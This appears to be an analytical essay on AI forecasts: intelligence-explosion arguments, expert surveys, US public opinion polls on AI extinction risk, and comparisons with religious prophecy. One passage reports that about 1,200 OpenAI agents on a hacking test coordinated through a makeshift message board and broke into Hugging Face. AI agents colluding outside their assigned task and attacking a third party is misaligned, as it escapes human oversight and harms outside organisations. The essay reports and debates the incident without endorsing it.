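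Their argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which addresses the gap in Good's reasoning. *r* is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the workforce. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^*r*, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1−*r*). If *r* is 0.7, each doubling of effort takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. If *r* is 1.5, it takes 0.71 times as long, and progress accelerates.

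Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. In the simple model above, reaching that pace requires software about 130 times as efficient as at the start if *r* is 1.9, but a million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2. Nobody knows whether a millionfold improvement is possible on the same computers.

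Chan and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles. If research experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and researchers lack direct evidence on how much of that delay they can avoid. Chan and colleagues judge that current productivity gains are below the threshold for an explosion, though probably approaching it. They therefore claim only that an explosion could happen and that governments should prepare for one.

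Letters and joint papers can show that eminent people hold a view, but because the signatories choose themselves, we need surveys to find out how many of their colleagues agree.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of them. In October 2023, AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. It surveyed a similar group in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the main figures.

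| Survey | Who answered | Event | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people invited | Machines can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | Full automation of all occupations | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15% of those reached) | HLMI | 2047 |
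| | | Full automation of all occupations | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors after screening (10% of those invited replied) | HLMI | 2042 |
| | | Full automation of all occupations | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Its panel of AI experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the oldest survey in the table, gave nearly the same date as the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. This doesn't mean that expert opinion barely moved in twelve years, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than HLMI. Their sample was also unusual, since about two thirds of it came from two conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the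 other on AGI. The AGI group gave a median of 2040, while the 29 people who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors gave 2050.

The AI Impacts series is better evidence of change because the HLMI question stayed the same. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues widened the sample between 2022 and 2023, but this probably does not explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

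In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. It later asked the same people again, which avoids the problem of a changing sample. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

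A much smaller poll from October 2026 produced far earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five years. The poll is too small to settle much, but the respondents who said AGI already exists must mean something less demanding than HLMI.

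### Why the dates differ so much

The largest gap is between answers to two questions in the same survey. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but did not give even odds of "full automation of labor" until 2116. Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Occupations are made up of tasks, so HLMI, which can do every task, should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close.

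Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation are so far apart, but the gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one sample. The two sets of questions differ in ways that might matter. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons first may make it harder to imagine machines that can do everything. Some respondents may also have pictured robots for occupations but only software for tasks, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

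If both questions describe the same event, the wording alone changed the answers, which is a framing effect. The difference between the answers also allows selective quotation, because a writer can accurately cite 2047 to show that AI researchers expect human-level machines soon, or 2116 to cast doubt on that claim.

The way Grace and colleagues asked for dates also affected the answers. They gave half of the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half periods, such as 10 and 20 years, and asked for the probability of arrival by then. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years (by 2040), and the second within 34 years (by 2057). The headline date of 2047 comes from giving both groups equal weight, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

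The method of combining answers also matters. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Suppose half of the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and the other half were certain it would take more than a century. The average would stay at 50% for a hundred years. If slightly more people were in the first group, the survey's 50% date would be 2030, and if slightly fewer were, it would be after 2120. Real answers are less extreme, but the same problem makes a single year a poor summary of a group that disagrees widely.

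The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert put the chance that it happens by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. For someone who gave exactly these answers, the overall chance is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

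That is later than the 2042 date for HLMI, even though the institute's AGI is easier to reach in some ways. It covers only occupations that are not mainly physical, and it can cost up to five times as much as human labour. But it must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, and more than half of a panel must agree that it has. People may also argue for years after AGI arrives about whether it exists, so a forecast of when they will agree can be later than a forecast of when it arrives.

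Forecasts about a panel's opinion are easy to misread. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the claim. But a forecaster could give the scenario a 5% chance and still expect 23% of a divided panel to choose it. The institute corrected the wording after criticism (see the update in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

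Critics also often complain about response rates. If the 85% who didn't reply to the 2023 survey had very different opinions from the 15% who did, the results would be poor evidence of what the field thinks. Grace and colleagues tried to keep people from taking part only because they worried about AI, by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation and paying $50 for a reply. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

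These precautions cannot correct for people missing from the list. Portfolio notes that the December 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. These researchers are among those who know the newest systems best, and they may expect faster progress. The heads of the leading companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger, much earlier than the institute's panel. Answers also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2023, those who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

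The newest AI Impacts results were 21 months old when they came out. Given how far the answers moved between 2022 and 2023, the same researchers might well give a different year today. Even the institute's 2026 survey was becoming outdated before it closed. Its experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

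Researchers who publish on AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting. A researcher who improves image recognition has seen how quickly one method advanced, but may know little about chip supply, investment or the labour market. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often done badly at it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

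Averaging many guesses can produce an accurate estimate if people err in different directions, but it does not remove an error they share. The framing effects suggest shared errors, since a change of wording moved whole groups' forecasts by decades. I trust the surveys as evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of human-level AI this century seriously, but I would not use them to choose between 2040 and 2060.

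### What researchers expect afterwards

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were divided about an intelligence explosion. In 2023 they read the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was only 20% within two years of HLMI, rising to 80% within thirty years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, so a growing belief in an explosion does not explain the earlier dates for HLMI.

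Most respondents also saw a chance of disaster without expecting one. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Nearly half of those who were optimistic overall also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In the survey's best-known result, one group gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive but lose control for good. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The answers were not entirely consistent. Another group gave a median of 10% to the same outcome coming specifically from people's inability to control AI, even though this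 is a special case of the first event and so cannot be more likely.

Portfolio reports that the median answer to the broader question rose from 5% to 10% in the December 2024 survey, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a small share of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%.

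Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but nobody has tested this. In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on the subject put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

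Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The definition included losses of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so this figure should not be counted as evidence on extinction.

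Researchers are also more worried about other dangers. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also described by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These findings are consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about something that is already happening.

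### Who disagrees, and with what

Few researchers say that human-level AI is impossible; only 3.9% did in the Cybernews poll. The poll also shows that people can doubt current methods without thinking that AGI is far off. In it, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have said both.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known dissenter. He agrees that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, but he rejects early dates based on language models and expects gradual improvement rather than a sudden explosion. He also rejects predictions of catastrophe, and has called fears of an AI takeover preposterous. In his view, intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and engineers can build systems whose goals keep them under control. Someone who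 expects an AI disaster could reply that even without a desire to dominate, a system might resist control because it needs resources or freedom of action to achieve some other goal. LeCun would have to show that engineers can set goals reliably enough to prevent this.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, mainly disputes the date. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. His five proposed tests included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions. Musk did not accept, but the offer made Marcus's position unusually easy to check. Marcus thinks human extinction is unlikely, yet in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems because he was worried about harm from unreliable AI and its misuse,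 neither of which requires superintelligence.

The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further than either of them in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He said that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, so he doubts the claim of possibility but does not deny it. He firmly rejects the other three claims as the AI companies present them. He thinks superintelligence is many key innovations away, that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough, and that the harm to expect in the near future is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

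Newport calls self-improving AI a "warmed-over" idea that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s, and complains that it lets people avoid the technical details. The age of the idea is not evidence against it, and the complaint does not apply to Chan and colleagues, who discuss diminishing returns, computing power, data and the length of training runs. Newport would need to explain which of these obstacles will stop self-improvement, and why. His stronger objection is that nobody has shown how to get from today's models to superintelligence.

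Newport also interprets a July 2026 attack differently from Chan and colleagues. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Newport blames reckless experimenters who removed restrictions from a fairly common technology, while Chan and colleagues treat the attack as an example of systems escaping human oversight. Both can be right, since careless testing would explain how the agents got out but not why they worked together once they had the chance.

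## What does the public think of the forecasts?

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). The statement gave no date, and neither did the one-sentence warning that AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. Pollsters ask the public to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely", which each person interprets for themselves, whereas AI researchers usually answer survey questions about extinction with a percentage.

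Polls about AI measure four different things: whether people believe superintelligence will come, whether they think it is dangerous, whether they want to slow it down, and how much they care. Someone can say yes to the first three and still rarely think about the subject.

### Belief that superintelligence will come

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, paid for a poll that asked Americans when they expected advanced AI. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI". The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman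 AI* (2025) reports that 49% then said developers would build expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. That is much sooner than 2042, the year by which AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence.

The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it benefits if the public seems to think such systems are close. Its results are therefore worth comparing with those of a pollster that has no such stake. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at particular tasks and how they expect it to compare in a decade.

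| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

No task on YouGov's list of 22 got a majority, either for today or for the next decade. For software and science, the answers for the two periods are almost the same. If half the public really expected superhuman AI by 2030, far more than 28% should expect AI to outdo professional scientists by 2036. Some of the mismatch may come from the different samples, or from the fifth of respondents who were unsure about science. But many people seem to have heard that superhuman AI is coming and accepted it without drawing any conclusion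 about what AI will be able to do.

The Yahoo poll has a similar puzzle. In it, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that people can no longer control it. At least 24% must have called both likely (61 + 63 − 100). Their answers could be consistent if "somewhat likely" can mean a 40% chance, but then some of the 53% who called destruction likely may not expect it.

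### Belief that it is dangerous

Since that poll, the share of Americans who appear to fear extinction has ranged from about a quarter to almost three quarters. The lowest figure is from The Argument, an online magazine (Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), and the highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Polls for Politico (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026) and for ABC News and the Washington Post (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*) fall in between.

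| Poll and sponsor | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
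| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Much of the spread between polls comes from what each pollster counted as a yes. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may reasonably be very concerned. Politico's widely quoted figure of about two thirds includes everyone who chose "moderate". Without those answers it falls to 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. So roughly a quarter to two fifths of Americans choose a strong answer when offered one, and many more choose a milder one.

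People consistently rate other dangers from AI higher. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September.

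More Americans are also pessimistic than optimistic about AI in general. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey that the centre commissioned from the research company SSRS. Of 1,330 adult citizens interviewed between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, and 17% expected it to be positive. Medical research was the exception, with 57% expecting AI to help. These answers are not evidence of what people think about superintelligence, because respondents may have been worried about scams and electricity bills.

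Americans worry about AI more than people in many other countries do. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Worry doesn't seem to keep people from using AI. Ipsos (2026) found in its international survey that a strong majority do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway.

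### How much does wording matter?

YouGov ran two polls on this question in April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter appeared. It first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that the questions before this one might have frightened people, since one mentioned the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 adult citizens. This time it moved the question about a pause to the end, began by asking about human extinction from any cause, listed AI alongside eight other threats, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned.

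That is good evidence that the first result did not depend on a leading questionnaire. In the second poll, AI ranked fifth of the nine threats. Two thirds each were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. A quarter were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and a quarter thought that at least somewhat likely.

YouGov also noticed that only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race before any cause was mentioned, while 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. The first share should have been at least as large as the second, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race is worried about the end of the human race. Naming a cause evidently makes people more likely to say they are concerned, so a poll that names only AI will tend to find more concern about AI than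 people would have brought up themselves.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 adults the same month and asked them to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. These numbers are much smaller than YouGov's, but the two polls don't conflict, because a person can be concerned about nine threats and still name only one as the most likely.

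Rethink Priorities also showed that responses depend heavily on the time frame. In YouGov's second poll, which set no date, 44% said that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities estimated that only 9% of adults thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Many people who call extinction likely apparently expect it after their own deaths, so the 53% in the Yahoo poll should not be compared with a researcher's estimate for the next decade.

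For policy questions, the test of wording was less conclusive. YouGov split its second sample into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it included the fears raised in the letter, and 60% when it added a reply from critics. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. But each group had only about 330 people, so chance could explain a gap of up to about seven points between two groups. The wording that included the fears had drawn 69% support in the first poll, about a week earlier. Either the order of the questions did affect the answers, or support was already falling.

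### The wish to slow down

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and already did before the warnings of September 2026. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that they favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a YouGov poll for the Economist on 9–11 May 2026, 71% said AI was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026). When the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question for a poll published in October, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

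Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Politico's respondents could say that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, or that development should continue for its benefits. They favoured a pause by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continued development would evidently prefer a slowdown.

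CBS found very little support for stopping AI. Most people thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. A country can't easily do both unless its rivals slow down too, and in most polls people don't have to choose between the two.

The strongest result comes from the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The condition "proven safe" probably raised the first figure, since few people would want an unsafe product and respondents didn't have to say what would count as proof. But the Fox poll, whose sponsor isn't campaigning for a pause, also found a large majority for caution, so the institute's questions may not fully explain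 the public's caution.

People might want AI to slow down to protect a quiet neighbourhood or a job, even if they don't believe in superintelligence. The October Ipsos poll found that 66% of Americans opposed new data centres, and 72% opposed one in their own community. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that in June 53% feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years.

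### How much people care

The Argument asked voters to name their two most important issues and to say whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as a top issue, and 25% of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI. Jain and his colleagues summarized this by saying that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity and "don't care".

If 27% of voters call extinction likely and 25% do so without ranking AI as a top issue, about 2% do both, or roughly 7% of those who call extinction likely. Another 4% of voters rank AI as a top issue but don't call extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Allowing for rounding, the two groups are about equally likely to rank AI as a top issue. Most of the few voters who do so must be thinking of something other than extinction, such as work.

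It would be too strong to say that people don't care, though. A voter who ranks AI third, after prices and health care, is counted the same as one who doesn't rank it at all. People also use such questions to say what they want politicians to fix now, and they may not believe that politicians can fix the problems with AI. In the October Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *The Terminator* in an interview with the Associated Press but said he could do nothing to control where AI would go.

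Someone can sincerely call extinction likely and still leave it off the list for other reasons. They may expect it in a century, as Rethink Priorities' results suggest many people do. Or they may think of it as something that will happen to society and not to them, even though it would kill everyone. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 61% said AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said it would affect their own lives a lot.

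Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If he is right, AI's low ranking could change quickly after an accident or a wave of layoffs. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because voters could not react afterwards.

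Rethink Priorities had offered a similar explanation in 2023. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried much more than others, but expecting extinction within fifty years was less closely linked to worry. The researchers suggested that people can picture losing a job and think about how they would adapt, whereas extinction is abstract and offers nothing to plan for.

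Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears gives a different ranking again. In the spring 2026 survey, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. So people do care about AI, but mainly about what it will do to institutions they already distrust.

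Another possibility is that the people who call extinction likely have never really considered it. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on unfamiliar subjects can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. The contradictory answers to Yahoo and the quarter who worry about alien invaders fit this explanation. People's answers could be unstable even though both of YouGov's 2023 polls found the same 46%, because the total doesn't change if as many people switch from yes to no as from no to yes.

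These polls are better evidence of distrust, both of AI and of the people who build it, than of what the public expects to happen. A considered forecast would include at least a rough date and be consistent with the person's other answers, but few of the polls ask for a date, and many of Yahoo's respondents contradicted themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust can be reasonable, and it matters a great deal in politics, but a majority or a low ranking in such a poll is almost no evidence about whether AI will destroy humanity.

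### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). He accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

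Days later Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, published his estimate of more than 10%, and news organizations around the world reported it. Hinton cautiously agreed on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". Salon reports that he wrote that a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" was all the regulation AI needed, and argued that holding it back would only help China. At the end of the month he met several technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves.

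About half of Politico's respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the same leaders, many people must think these leaders are sincere about the danger without trusting them to handle it.

It is much harder to say whether the episode changed anyone's mind. According to Landymore's headline, most Americans are "now" terrified, but Politico's interviews began on 13 September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so they cannot show what people thought before. The Yahoo poll had already found a fearful majority eleven months earlier. In Ipsos polls for Reuters, 61% believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilization (Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023)), and 58% feared in August 2025 that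 it could put the future of humankind at risk, as GovTech reports. The September warnings did not create this fear, though they may have strengthened it.

To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same way before and after, which Quinnipiac did with one question. In September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the university called little changed from its poll of 30 March. But a question about daily life is a poor test of whether warnings about extinction persuaded people, because someone could be convinced by Hubinger and still find a chatbot useful.

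Comparisons between different pollsters are less reliable. The share who said that AI was developing too fast was 71% in YouGov's poll in May and 64% in the AP-NORC poll in October. Nearly all of the difference was among Republicans, at 68% in the first poll and about half in the second. Democrats were at about three quarters in both. The difference among Republicans could come from the pollsters' different samples and wordings rather than from Trump's dismissal persuading his own party. When YouGov (2026) put a similar question to a new sample about three weeks after its May poll, the figure was ten points lower for independents and six points lower for Democrats, with no comparable event to explain it. A gap between two pollsters could easily be larger.

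Sampling error also hides small effects. A poll of about 2,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 3.1 (2.2 × √2). If the warnings had convinced 2% of American adults, more than five million people, two such polls would probably not have detected the change.

YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race is the most useful here, because YouGov has asked it several times. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in a poll at the end of 2024, which MarketingProfs describes, and was 37% in March 2025. If YouGov had also asked the question in August and October 2026, the results would show whether concern had risen between those months. They still could not separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from the effects of Trump's reply, the attack on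 Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the election campaigns against data centres. To isolate the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have to show them to a randomly chosen half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers.

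## How far do the forecasts resemble religious prophecy?

In September 2026, when Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax, Shyam Sankar called AI risk a "doomsday cult". Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and governments. Such comparisons are much older than the warnings. Readers usually credit the phrase "rapture of the nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, whose 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* has a version of it, "the Rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that Jesus will lift his followers into the sky in the rapture, and the joke is that programmers are waiting for a computer to do it.

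Critics have used the cult label against people who want opposite things. The blog post *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) applied "Robot Cult" to transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including those on the left who hoped automation would free people from work. Sankar's remark was about people who think AI is dangerous. That belief is also more widespread than "cult", which suggests a small, closed group, would imply. In Politico's poll that month, more than a third of Americans saw at least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity.

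Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. Their writings contain three claims, which need different evidence:

- The ideas descend historically from Christian apocalypticism, the belief that God will soon end the present world and replace it with a better one. A historian would have to trace how the ideas passed from one group of people to the next.
- The ideas have the same form as apocalyptic beliefs. A critic would need a list of features that apocalyptic beliefs have and ordinary forecasts lack.
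- People hold the ideas for the same reasons. This requires evidence about the believers, such as whether their opinions change when the facts do.

### Where did the ideas come from?

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, attributes the belief in transcendently intelligent computers to "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", drawing mainly on the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation, God will soon defeat evil and set up a new kingdom, whose inhabitants will receive glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted that technology would soon overcome the limits of the body, and that people would upload their minds into computers and live forever as software. They also expected computers to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough.

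Similarity alone does not show that the forecasts came from religious prophecy, because people in different places can arrive at the same hope. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, begins his history with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who sought immortality. He also cites a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom without war in which people live for 80,000 years.

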